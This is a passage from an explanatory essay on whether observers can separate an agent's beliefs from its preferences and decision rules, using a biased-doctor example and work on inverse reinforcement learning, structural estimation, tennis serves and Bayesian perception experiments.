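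An observer who knows the true error rates can therefore tell that Doctor A is biased without knowing how sure she needs to be, because no doctor with accurate beliefs about the test has a ratio of 0.63. But the observer can't tell from the ratio which pair of wrong error rates she believes in. A doctor can also have the correct ratio of 1 and still be biased, for example by counting every result twice or by thinking the test is wrong only 10% of the time. A short record contains few mixtures of results, so it only narrows the ratio to a range.

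### How Interpole breaks the tie

In the BIAS simulation, Interpole put the doctor's threshold at about 90%, not 75%, so something must have separated Doctor A from Doctor B. The explanation lies partly in the information Hüyük and colleagues supplied. The doctor's starting belief of 50% rules out Doctor C but not Doctor B, because a 50% belief has log-odds of zero, and halving the log-odds leaves it unchanged.

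The rest comes mainly from the shape of Interpole's decision rule, in which the log-ratio of two action probabilities is a linear function of belief. For the simulated doctor, the log-ratio of stopping to testing again is 32 × (belief in health − 0.9). Belief is a nonlinear function of log-odds, so Doctor B, whose log-odds are half of Doctor A's, could match her behaviour only with a rule that is nonlinear in his own belief, which Interpole doesn't allow. If his rule gives the same probabilities as hers after one negative test and after two, he declares the patient healthy 98% of the time after three, compared with 89% for her. Interpole's estimate of what the doctor believes about the test therefore depends partly on small differences like this.

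Economists call this identification by functional form. It works if the assumed form is right, but nobody has shown that doctors' choices depend linearly on probability. If their chances of stopping depended on log-odds instead, A and B would match exactly.

An observer who fitted Interpole's rule to such doctors could draw badly wrong conclusions about them. Near 50%, belief changes almost in proportion to log-odds, so a straight line in one is nearly a straight line in the other. If the observer used only the actions and also had to estimate η, the fit would keep improving as the multiplier shrank towards zero. The result would describe a doctor who thinks the test is almost worthless and stops when barely more than 50% sure. Interpole's observation likelihood would counteract this, but only by pulling the estimate towards the test's true error rates.

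#### Sharpness and distance

The inverse temperature η causes a similar but smaller problem. The slope of 32 in the formula is 4η times the distance between the two actions' points, with η = 10 and points 0.8 apart, at 1.3 and 0.5. Setting η to 1 and moving the points to 4.9 and −3.1, which are 8 apart, leaves the slope and the midpoint of 0.9 unchanged. If these are the only two actions, the two models give each action the same probability at every belief. Fixing η at 1 for the Alzheimer's records therefore did not limit the behaviour the model could fit, but the distance between the fitted points has no meaning by itself.

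A third action changes this if all the points lie on the same line as the beliefs. The doctor's two boundaries, at 10% and 90%, then determine how far apart the outer points are, and the slopes determine η. The version of Doctor B described above has boundaries at 25% and 75% and would need an η of about 21. The BIAS simulation supplied the true value of 10, which was therefore also evidence against this version, but an observer of real doctors wouldn't have that value.

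#### Names for the states

Interpole's likelihood also stays the same if the observer swaps the labels of the two hidden states in T, O, the initial belief and the actions' points. Three states have six equivalent orderings. The observer has to decide which state to call "dementia", usually from the test results that go with it.

This assumes that the doctor connects results with disease in the normal way. Suppose another doctor thinks the test misses 60% of the sick and flags 80% of the healthy. After two negatives he is 90% sure that the patient is sick, yet he declares the patient healthy. He has both the meaning of the test and the purpose of a diagnosis backwards, so he acts like Doctor A in every case. Observers will dismiss him as absurd, but only because they already assume that doctors want to identify sick patients.

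### Can simplicity settle it?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result about such cases. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, so it includes false beliefs as well as poor choices. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more of her behaviour could not help.

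For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner (a decision rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) produces π from R. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always does π produces π from every R. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function as a description of what the person wants.

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and show that three degenerate explanations are about as simple as any can be:

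- The person wants nothing and follows π as a fixed routine.
- She wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and at each moment takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and at each moment takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these explanations needs little more than a description of π. Any other explanation of her behaviour must also contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much shorter. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

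The third explanation reverses what the person wants and also reverses the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. This works for every planner and reward, and the new explanation is about as simple as the old one. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

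Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture informally that a reasonable account of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A reasonable account would have to specify the strength of each bias, for example how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational.

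This conjecture is the weakest part of the paper. Critics have replied that human behaviour is complex, and a complicated account of desires and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. They add that the same reasoning would count against physics, since one could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists every event. The objection is serious, but it doesn't affect the reversal argument, which doesn't depend on how complex a reasonable account is.

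*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that, for prediction, it doesn't matter which of two observationally equivalent theories we use. The choice matters a great deal when we want to help someone, so the comparison with physics also fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

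#### A hand of poker

A poker hand gives a more realistic case than the degenerate explanations, which an observer might ignore as too odd. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised, and she must call or fold. She may want to win money, or be attracted to Bob and want him to win so that he will be in a good mood later.

| | Alice thinks Bob has the weaker hand | Alice thinks Bob has the straight flush |
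|---|---|---|
| She wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win it | Fold | Call |

If she calls, she may expect to win and want money, or expect to lose and want to lose, and calling is sensible in both cases. Her call rules out the other two of the four combinations, but every belief and every motive in the table remains possible. Her earlier hands might not show which combination is true, since she could have played hard to make Bob's final victory more enjoyable. Asking her might not either, because people have reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Giving her a third option, such as raising again, could distinguish the four combinations, but a fuller description would also allow more beliefs and motives.

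#### When the ambiguity starts to matter

As with the forager, explanations that fit past behaviour equally well can lead to different advice about a new situation. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. The responder regards offers below 40% as unfair. She may reject one because she dislikes unfairness, to a degree F, or because she expects a reputation for toughness to benefit her later, by an amount I. She accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds F + I.

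Suppose the sum of F and I is 0.2. An observer can't tell whether F is 0.15 and I is 0.05 or the reverse, however many games he watches. He then has to make her an offer in a game that both know won't be repeated, so only F counts. If he began 90% sure that F was 0.05, he is still 90% sure. He offers just above 5%, because his expected share is then about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, slightly more than the 0.85 he would be sure to keep by offering just above 15%. If F is 0.15, she rejects the offer and both get nothing.

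#### What would have to come from outside

Rawat and Rust describe a milder ambiguity about rewards that remains even if the person plans perfectly and has accurate beliefs. The observer can add a bonus to the reward for arriving in a state and subtract the same bonus for leaving it, with an adjustment for delay. The bonuses cancel along every route, so the best plan stays the same. Watching the person in an environment that works differently enough can resolve this ambiguity. It doesn't resolve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because any reward is compatible with any behaviour in every environment if there are no restrictions on how the person might plan.

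Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which can't be inferred from behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because we routinely judge each other's motives and mistakes and often agree.

It is unclear how many assumptions would be needed to separate preferences from beliefs and biases. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough. An algorithm that had learned roughly what a preference is could then use everything people have written about the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for that, and the algorithm makes serious errors whenever it moves beyond its examples. More text wouldn't help, because an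 algorithm that couldn't distinguish them would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour.

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes using what people approve of as a second source of evidence. Someone who regularly eats a doughnut on the way to the café may disapprove of doing so. If her preferences and beliefs are the same when she acts and when she judges, the conflict between her action and her judgment must come from bias. Approval can be biased too, so an observer would still need some labels, but perhaps fewer.

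Knowing an agent's goals can also help separate its beliefs from its decision rule. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains how an agent's behaviour can reveal its model of the world if the observer knows its utility and can see how it responds to a range of interventions. Telling the doctors apart takes much less information. Assuming that they want to identify sick patients excludes the one who has everything backwards, and knowing the starting belief excludes Doctor C. To separate A from B, the observer needs only one more number, such as the false-alarm rate that the doctor assumes.

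## Which assumptions or extra data separate beliefs from decisions?

One more number would be enough to distinguish Doctor A from Doctor B, but behaviour usually leaves many more numbers undetermined. Consider an agent that can see which of five states it is in and has three possible actions in each. Its behaviour consists of ten free probabilities, two for each state. To explain that behaviour, an observer needs 15 rewards, 60 probabilities for how the agent thinks its actions change the state, and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust generalise this count and conclude that behaviour alone cannot determine the explanation. The missing numbers have to come from assumptions or extra data, and if they are wrong, the fitted model may still match the behaviour perfectly.

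### Assuming that the agent is right about the environment

The most common remedy is to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) shows what an observer can learn about an agent in a POMDP under this assumption. The agent updates by Bayes' rule and plans well, but each action also brings a small random bonus that only the agent sees, so it doesn't always act the same way at the same belief. With a standard choice of distribution for the bonuses, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(b, a)), as in the reward-based models described earlier.

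Their first result concerns the environment. If the observer knows the number of hidden states and the agent's initial belief, two periods of data determine how states change and how observations arise. To see how this could work, suppose that half of the patients at a clinic are sick and 50% of first tests are positive. This fits a test with a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f of 40% each, but it also fits a test with rates of 10% each. At a second clinic, 20% of patients are sick and 44% of first tests are positive. Together, the clinics give two equations:

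0.5(1 − m) + 0.5f = 0.50 and 0.2(1 − m) + 0.8f = 0.44

The only solution is 40% for both rates. Second tests then show whether patients' states change in between.

The theorem doesn't explicitly require a second clinic, but its proof needs records that start from different initial beliefs, which a second clinic could provide. The proof assumes that the overall share of positive results determines the separate shares among the sick and the healthy, but a single average can't determine both. Different initial beliefs aren't always enough. With three hidden states and a yes-or-no test, two periods give fewer equations than unknowns, however many clinics there are. The theorem also excludes cases where a new observation completely overrides the agent's earlier beliefs.

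#### From choices to rewards

The second result concerns rewards. Choice probabilities reveal only how much better one action is than another:

log(π(a | b) ÷ π(a₀ | b)) = Q(b, a) − Q(b, a₀)

To turn these differences into rewards, the observer needs to know the reward of one reference action a₀ in every state, the discount factor and the distribution of the random bonuses. The total value of the reference action then satisfies an equation with exactly one solution, and the observer can calculate the other rewards. For the doctor, the reference action might be "declare healthy", with a reward of 0 if the patient is healthy and −9 if he is sick.

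Fixing the reference rewards in advance assumes much of what an auditor wants to find out. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because wrong reference rewards can make predictions about new circumstances wrong. If the doctor's true reward for a missed case were −4, an observer who entered −9 would underestimate the reward for treating a sick patient by 5, and nothing in the doctor's behaviour would reveal the error.

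They also give an extreme case, similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person who wants only to do whatever she does. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model fits any behaviour.

#### When the initial belief is unknown

In Chang and colleagues' third result, an observer who doesn't know the agent's initial belief gets a range of estimates. The range shrinks to the true values as the records lengthen, because agents who start with different beliefs but see the same observations gradually come to agree. Suppose that between tests, healthy patients had a 10% chance of falling ill and ill patients had a 10% chance of recovering. Ignoring the effect of the test results, a gap of 25 percentage points between two doctors' starting beliefs would shrink by a fifth at each step, to under 3 points after ten steps.

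The proof requires the gap to shrink by at least some fixed proportion each time, which doesn't happen if the hidden state never changes. Our doctors' patients neither fall ill nor recover, so two doctors who interpret the test the same way always keep the same gap in log-odds. Longer records therefore don't help separate Doctor A from Doctor C, who starts with a different belief.

None of the three theorems covers a biased agent, because in Chang and colleagues' model the same probabilities generate the observations and determine the agent's beliefs. Applied to Doctor A, the method would give the same wrong result as the two-step method, that she settles for 69% certainty. The step from choices to rewards would still work, though, because it uses only what the agent expects. An observer who had learned the agent's subjective model in some other way could use it in place of the environment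 dynamics.

#### Bus engines

Chang and colleagues tested their method on the problem of when to replace a bus's engine. The hidden state is whether the engine is in good or bad condition, and the observation is how far the bus travels each month. They simulated 3,000 buses over 100 periods. Every estimated probability was within 0.006 of its true value, and every cost was within 0.012. Withholding the initial beliefs made almost no difference over 100 periods. Even with eight periods, the estimated dynamics were within 0.1 of their true values.

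Chang and colleagues then analysed real maintenance records from a bus fleet. Rust had used these records in 1987 to model the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the fleet's maintenance manager. In Rust's model, Zurcher responds to an engine's total mileage. Adding a hidden condition raised the log-likelihood from −4,495 to −3,819, which they report as a 17.7% improvement. That percentage is not very informative because it would change if the mileage were recorded more finely, but six extra parameters would not produce a 676-point gain by chance.

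According to the fitted model, buses with bad engines travel less and cost more to maintain. Their mileage rises by two 2,500-mile bands in 6% of months, compared with 59% for buses with good engines. At 300,000 miles, a bad engine costs about $120 a month to maintain and a good one about $28.

The better fit is weaker evidence about Zurcher than it looks. The log-likelihood covers mileage as well as his decisions, and he rarely replaced an engine, so most of the improvement probably comes from better mileage predictions. The hidden "condition" might partly stand for something else that keeps a bus on short routes, such as its age. The method also assumes that Zurcher judged his engines correctly, so the results can't be used to test whether he did.

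### Taking the payoffs as given

Sometimes an observer knows what an agent wants and can treat its beliefs as the main unknown. Rawat and Rust give the example of *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), in which Anderson, Rosen and colleagues study professional players. They assume that a server wants to win the current service game, so a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. On each serve he aims to the receiver's left or right, or at the receiver's body. To choose well, he needs to know how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. These probabilities may depend on the score and on where he aimed his last two first serves.

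Anderson and colleagues estimated the actual probabilities from match records. There are 324 combinations of score and recent serves, and describing each separately would take 4,536 parameters for every pair of players, so they used a simpler model with 44. They then worked out what probabilities a server would have to believe for his choices to make sense. The answer depends on how far ahead he plans, so they tried three versions, where he tries to win the game, the current point or just the current serve.

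The version with the current point usually fitted best. Under the beliefs estimated with that version, servers would have gained almost nothing by planning further ahead. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' main problem is false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not an inability to optimise. They estimate that if Rafael Nadal had made the best use of the actual probabilities, his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would have risen from 71% to 91.5%. Small improvements add up because a game contains several points. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games.

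An auditor would like to separate doctors' beliefs from their decisions in this way, but it is easier to do in tennis, because the rules define winning and the score shows how every serve turned out, whereas a doctor's records don't show which patients were sick. Rawat and Rust note that the tennis study also had to restrict the form that a server's beliefs could take.

The diagnosis depends on the model assuming the right payoff. A server who varies his serves to stay unpredictable may give up a few points now to win more later. A model that counts only the current game could mistake this for a false belief about which serves work. Anderson and colleagues recognise the problem and advise players against adopting the best strategy from the study's calculations, since receivers would learn to expect it. But they also calculated less predictable strategies, which still won significantly more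 games than the players' own, so a wish to be unpredictable is unlikely to fully explain why the players won fewer games.

I find the choice between planning horizons less convincing. Anderson and colleagues nearly always reject the version in which servers plan for the whole game, because it implies that servers are more pessimistic than the actual probabilities warrant. But servers who planned that far ahead and really were that pessimistic would make the same choices. Whether servers make a mistake at all is also disputed. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), using nearly 500,000 serves, supported the older finding that serves in different directions win equally often, as they should if players choose well.

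### Changing the environment or the goal

Data from a second environment can supply some of the missing numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who see the state and take better actions more often, though not always. They first show that a single environment leaves one free number for each state, because of the ambiguity described earlier, in which bonuses for arriving in and leaving states cancel out. For the agent with five states, five of the 15 rewards are therefore free.

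They then prove that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, if the agent wants the same things in both and its actions have sufficiently different effects. Two discount factors can also be enough. For example, suppose students decide whether to take a course that has an immediate effect c on their well-being and a benefit R a year later. Their log-odds of taking it are c + γR, where γ is the discount factor. If patient students (γ = 0.9) take it 69% of the time, their log-odds are 0.8. This fits a slightly unpleasant course with a large benefit (c = −0.1, R = 1), but also an enjoyable course with a smaller benefit (c = 0.35, R = 0.5). If impatient students with the same tastes (γ = 0.5) take it 60% of the time, their log-odds are 0.4, and only the first explanation fits both groups.

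The estimate of R is reliable only if the two groups' discount factors differ enough. An error of 0.05 in one of the log-odds changes the estimate by about 0.13 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.85.

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how each environment works and that the agent acts on the same knowledge. If that is false, there may be no reward function that fits both environments, and the observer would then at least know that something is wrong. But a false belief can also lead to an incorrect reward function that fits both.

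#### A new test for the doctors

A change of environment can also help when doctors are biased, if the observer knows what they believe about the new environment. Suppose Doctors A and B act identically with the old test. The hospital then introduces a second test that is wrong 20% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and the doctors accept this figure. One negative result makes Doctor A 80% sure that a patient is healthy. She requires 90%, so she tests again. Doctor B requires only 75%, so he sends the patient home.

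If Doctor B suspected that the manufacturer was exaggerating and gave each result half its proper weight, he would also need two negative results and would again look like Doctor A. So the method works only if the doctors believe the published figure. It also doesn't separate Doctor A from Doctor C, because any test they interpret the same way moves their log-odds by the same amount.

#### Agents that can pursue many goals

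An observer who can set an agent's goals can use the agent's choices to infer what it predicts. Richens and colleagues (2025) showed that an observer can recover a model of the environment from the behaviour of an agent that is competent at a wide range of goals. They assumed that the agent could see the state and performed well even on its worst goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) required only good performance on average and allowed the agent to choose at random.

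Nayebi's proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30% of the time. Before trying the action n times, the agent must bet on whether it will reach the state more than k times or at most k times. The observer repeats this with every value of k from 0 to n and notes where the agent switches from betting on "more than k" to betting on "at most k". With n = 10, a perfect agent switches at k = 3, and Nayebi's formula gives an estimate of 25%. With n = 100, it switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 29.5%. The average error has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and another that depends on how often the agent bets badly.

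The theorem guarantees that a competent agent's implied model is close to the truth. An auditor could also use the same bets to measure an agent's belief, even a wrong one, if the agent is trying to win the bet. For example, an agent that wrongly thought the probability was 20% would switch at about 20 out of 100.

The result is weaker if the state is hidden, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. For this case, Nayebi proves that an agent which does well on such bets must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. The observer learns about the agent's predictions, but not which hidden states the agent assumes.

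For our doctors, predictions would be enough. They could bet on whether the next result will be positive.

| Doctor | Expected chance of a positive first result | Expected chance of a positive after one negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 61% | 58% |
| C | 50% | 44% |
| One who starts at 50% and reads the test correctly | 50% | 48% |

Doctor B thinks the test is less informative about the patient, so a negative result changes his prediction less. These bets separate all four doctors without any mention of disease. They wouldn't identify the absurd doctor who has the meaning of the test backwards, because he makes the same predictions as Doctor A. But an observer who has only logged decisions can't ask for bets.

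### Finding something that affects only beliefs

An observer who can't run experiments may still be able to separate beliefs from preferences in existing data by using an exclusion restriction. This is the assumption that some observed factor affects beliefs but not preferences, or the reverse. If behaviour changes with a factor that affects only beliefs, the change must come from beliefs.

Economists use this idea to study competition, where a firm's expected profit depends on what it thinks its rivals will do. Aguirregabiria describes a natural example, a variable that affects one firm's costs but doesn't directly affect the other firms' profits. A rival's rent matters to a café owner only because it affects whether the rival opens next door.

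Suppose the owner's log-odds of opening a café are 1 − 3B, where B is the probability she assigns to the rival opening. The observer doesn't know the 1, the 3 or her beliefs, but can see how often she and the rival open at three levels of the rival's rent.

| Rival's rent | How often the rival opens | How often she opens | How often she would open if her beliefs were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 15% | 15% |
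| Medium | 50% | 52% | 38% |
| High | 10% | 67% | 67% |

Her expected profit falls in proportion to B, so if her beliefs were correct, equal changes in the rival's probability would produce equal changes in her log-odds. The rival's probability falls by 40 percentage points each time, but her log-odds rise by 1.8 and then by only 0.6, so at least one of her beliefs must be wrong.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, prove that an observer can use exclusion restrictions of this kind to test for biased beliefs in games that unfold over time, without assuming a particular formula for profits. To measure the bias, according to the working-paper version, the observer must combine the restriction with estimates of the beliefs at several values of the special variable. In the café example, two values are enough. If the owner is right about the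 rival when the rent is low and when it is high, the observer can solve for the 1 and the 3, and then find that at medium rent she expects the rival to open only 30% of the time.

The test misses some biases. If she always believed the rival was half as likely to open as it really was, her log-odds would still rise in equal steps, and she would look like someone with correct beliefs who minded competition half as much. The same ambiguity of scale hides the difference between Doctors A and B.

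The restriction may also be false. If both cafés have the same landlord, a high rent for the rival may mean a high rent for her too. An observer who overlooked this would mistake her response to her own costs for evidence about her beliefs.

For the doctors, the factor could be how common the disease is. Suppose they both know that only a quarter of the patients on one ward are sick. Doctor A starts 75% sure that a patient there is healthy, and needs one negative result to reach 90%. Doctor B is already sure enough and sends the patient home without a test. The comparison assumes that the ward doesn't affect how much they mind missing a case. If Doctor A worried less about patients on this ward and accepted 75% certainty, she would behave like Doctor B. Studies of courts and hospitals rely on similar restrictions, and critics often question whether they hold.

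### Measuring more than actions

The most direct way to find out what people believe is to ask them. After two negative results, Doctor A would say that she was 90% sure and Doctor B that he was 75% sure. Their answers would be enough to separate their beliefs from their decision rules, if they answered honestly and acted on the beliefs they reported.

An observer can encourage honesty with a scoring rule, a payment that depends on the stated probability and the true outcome. One such rule charges the square of the error. If Doctor B believes the patient is 75% likely to be healthy and says so, he pays 0.0625 if the patient is healthy and 0.5625 if he is sick, for an expected penalty of 0.1875. If he says 90% instead to seem more careful, his expected penalty rises to 0.21. The incentive can fail because, as Tsakas points out, money may be worth more to someone in one state than in the other.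 The rule also requires someone to establish whether the patient was sick.

#### Response times

Response times are useful for a different distinction. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two limits and then responds. If the evidence accumulates at an average rate v, the limits are at +a and −a, and the noise has a standard size, then:

chance of a correct response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va)) and average time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(va)

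Someone with v = 1 and a = 1 and someone with v = 2 and a = 0.5 are both right 88% of the time, because the second person gets clearer evidence but is less cautious. Their choices alone wouldn't distinguish them, but their response times would, since the second person responds four times as fast. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that response times make estimates of decision models more reliable.

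But response times wouldn't separate Doctor A from Doctor B. The number of tests a doctor orders is already a kind of response time, and these two always order the same number. Timing can show how clear the evidence was relative to the person's caution, but not how informative the person thinks the evidence is.

#### Speech

Kang and colleagues themselves use speech. They studied 400 older adults in a test for cognitive impairment, in which each person gives spoken directions for a shopping trip round a supermarket. A language model converts the transcript into movements on a map. The researchers then fit two sets of parameters to each person:

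- An action parameter η measures how strongly the person favours better moves. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(η × Q(s, a)), where Q is its value in the task.
- Four effort parameters describe how long the person speaks, how much they say, how many exchanges they need with the assessor and how long they pause, given the moves they make.

The probability of the whole record is the product of an action part and an effort part, so the two sets of parameters can be estimated separately. To check this, Kang and colleagues varied one characteristic in partly simulated records, and the matching estimate changed while the others barely did. They also simulated two groups with nearly the same overall speech statistics. Those statistics distinguished the groups no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.50), while the model's parameters separated them almost perfectly (0.996). Both tests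 share the main limitation of Interpole's simulations, since the records came from the kind of model being fitted.

The method separates choices from effort, but it doesn't estimate beliefs. It uses the same values Q for everyone, calculated from the real layout and the official goals. Someone who plans a sensible route to where she wrongly thinks the eggs are will get a low η, as if she didn't care how long the trip was. The transcript might contain the information needed to correct this, if she says where she expects to find the eggs, but the model uses only the directions and the amount of speech.

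### What each remedy requires

Each of these remedies moves the uncertainty to whatever the observer has taken for granted.

| Remedy | What the observer needs | What becomes identifiable | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume correct beliefs (Chang and colleagues) | Number of hidden states, varied initial beliefs, discount factor, noise distribution, rewards of one action | Environment dynamics and the other rewards | False beliefs look like unusual preferences |
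| Take payoffs as given (Anderson and colleagues) | The payoff, how far ahead the agent plans, a simple form for its beliefs | Subjective model | Other motives look like false beliefs |
| Compare two environments or discount factors (Cao and colleagues) | Dynamics that the agent also knows, the same rewards in both cases | Rewards, up to a constant | No reward fits, or a wrong one does |
| Introduce a new test | Doctors who accept its published accuracy | Differences in required certainty between doctors with the same starting belief | Distrust of the test looks like caution |
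| Set many goals or bets (Nayebi) | Freedom to choose the goals, an agent that tries to achieve them | Dynamics if the state is visible, otherwise predictions | Careless bets look like false predictions |
| Use an exclusion restriction (Aguirregabiria and Magesan) | A factor that affects only beliefs, and some beliefs already known | The other beliefs, and the payoffs | Changes in preferences look like biased beliefs |
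| Ask for beliefs | Honest answers that match the beliefs acted on | The belief, and from it the decision rule | A misreported belief looks like a faulty decision rule |
| Record response times | A correct model of how evidence accumulates | Caution and clarity of evidence, relative to the noise | Slow movements or distractions may look like caution |
| Record speech (Kang and colleagues) | Task values that apply to everyone | Sensitivity to those values, and verbal effort | False beliefs about the task look like insensitivity |

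## What have controlled experiments on perception shown?

Experiments on perception can test some of these remedies more strictly than medical records can. In a typical experiment, a person sees two flashes and then tries to reproduce the interval between them by pressing a button. The experimenter chooses the intervals, can decide how to penalise errors, and can repeat the task hundreds of times. He can then fit a model to the person's responses to estimate which intervals she expected and which errors she minded, and compare these estimates with the intervals and penalties he set.

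In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar, 2012), participants reproduced time intervals drawn from distributions that ranged from uniform to highly skewed or two-peaked, and the researchers also varied how errors affected the feedback. Comparing a participant's inferred beliefs with the true frequencies is an imperfect test, because the experimenter knows how often each interval occurred but not how often the participant thought it did. If the inferred beliefs differ from the true frequencies, either the participant or the model may be wrong.

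### Prior, likelihood and loss function

Researchers in this field usually describe a participant with three components:

- The prior gives the probability she assigns to each possible stimulus before she perceives anything.
- The likelihood gives the probability of a particular sensory impression for each possible stimulus.
- The loss function gives the cost of each possible error.

The prior corresponds to the doctor's starting belief, and the likelihood corresponds to the error rates she assumes. Bayes' rule combines the two into a belief about the stimulus. The participant then gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, so the loss function determines the decision rule.

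Suppose a participant thinks an interval lasted 700 ms with probability 40%, 800 ms with probability 30% and 1,000 ms with probability 30%. If all errors are equally bad, her best answer is the most probable value, 700 ms. If the loss is the size of the error, her best answer is the median, 800 ms. If the loss is the square of the error, her best answer is the mean, 820 ms. An observer who sees only the answer has to work out how much of it came from the belief and how much from the loss.

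### Different components, same answer

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, describe the ambiguity in general terms. For an impression x, the participant chooses the answer ŝ that minimises

Σₛ likelihood(x | s) × prior(s) × loss(ŝ, s)

where the sum is over the possible stimuli s. An observer can multiply the prior by a function φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s). If φ₁(s) × φ₂(s) × φ₃(s) is the same constant for every stimulus, the best answer doesn't change. For example, a participant who thinks long intervals are common may give the same answers as one who thinks they are half as common but minds errors on them twice as much. Doctors A and C differ in the same way.

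The likelihood is more constrained than the formula alone implies. For each stimulus, the probabilities of all possible impressions must sum to one, so a φ₂ that is the same for every impression must equal 1. Over a whole experiment, the remaining trade-off is therefore between the prior and the loss.

Researchers often restrict the loss by assuming that it depends only on the size of the error, so that being wrong by 50 ms is equally bad for short and long intervals. This rules out the example above, but some ambiguity can remain. Suppose two participants, Ruth and Tom, both have a sense of time whose errors grow in proportion to the interval. Ruth expects intervals around 700 ms and Tom around 732 ms. In each case the logarithm of the interval follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ruth minimises squared errors, so she answers with the mean of her belief, which is above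 the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. Tom minimises absolute errors and answers with the median. His higher expectation exactly offsets the difference, and both follow the rule

log(answer) = w × log(x) + (1 − w) × log(732)

The weight w is larger when their senses are more precise. If w is one half and an interval feels like 800 ms, both answer 765 ms.

### Testing an experiment before running it

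Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar propose a way to find out in advance whether an experiment could separate the components. The experimenter first describes a typical participant, the reference observer, using pilot data, earlier studies or educated guesses. An algorithm then looks for other observers who would respond almost identically. It scores each one by how much less probable her model makes the reference observer's data, on average:

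expected loss of log-likelihood ≈ N × Σᵢ Pᵢ × Dᵢ

The expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of the reference observer over another observer is N Σᵢ PᵢDᵢ, where N is the number of trials, Pᵢ is how often stimulus i appears, and Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two observers' responses to it. If the average divergence is 0.002, then 1,000 trials favour the reference observer by a factor of only about 7, and 5,000 trials by a factor of about 22,000. If the divergence is zero, more trials don't help to tell the observers apart. With this formula, the experimenter doesn't need to simulate many complete experiments.

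Acerbi and colleagues applied the method to interval timing. Their reference observer did 500 trials with intervals of 494 to 847 ms and 500 with intervals of 847 to 1,200 ms. The method recovered her priors rather poorly, usually making them too narrow, because noise in her senses and noise in her button presses have similar effects on her responses. If the algorithm attributes too much of the scatter to her button presses, it underestimates the noise in her senses. It must then infer a narrower prior to match how strongly her expectations pull her answers.

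They compared this design with three others and estimated how likely each was to recover the prior best.

| Design | Chance of recovering the prior best |
|---|---|
| Two ranges of intervals, 500 trials each | 6% |
| One range, 1,000 trials | 13% |
| Two ranges, with feedback that encourages a narrower loss function | 2% |
| Two ranges, with motor noise measured separately | 79% |

Doubling the trials for one range improved recovery a little, but measuring the participant's motor noise improved it much more. The feedback gave the experimenter more control over the loss, but it made recovery worse because the data contained little information about how narrow the loss function was.

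The second case used the known finding in vision that people expect objects to move slowly. The reference observer judged speeds at a high and a low contrast, and the method recovered both her prior and her sensory noise fairly reliably. The results were still good when Acerbi and colleagues stopped assuming that she knew how noisy her own senses were, although the method tended to underestimate the noise she assumed at high contrast. This variation is the closest to the case of Doctor A, who is wrong about the quality of her evidence. But the reference observer was right about her senses, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect an observer who was wrong about them.

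### Did people learn the components or only the answers?

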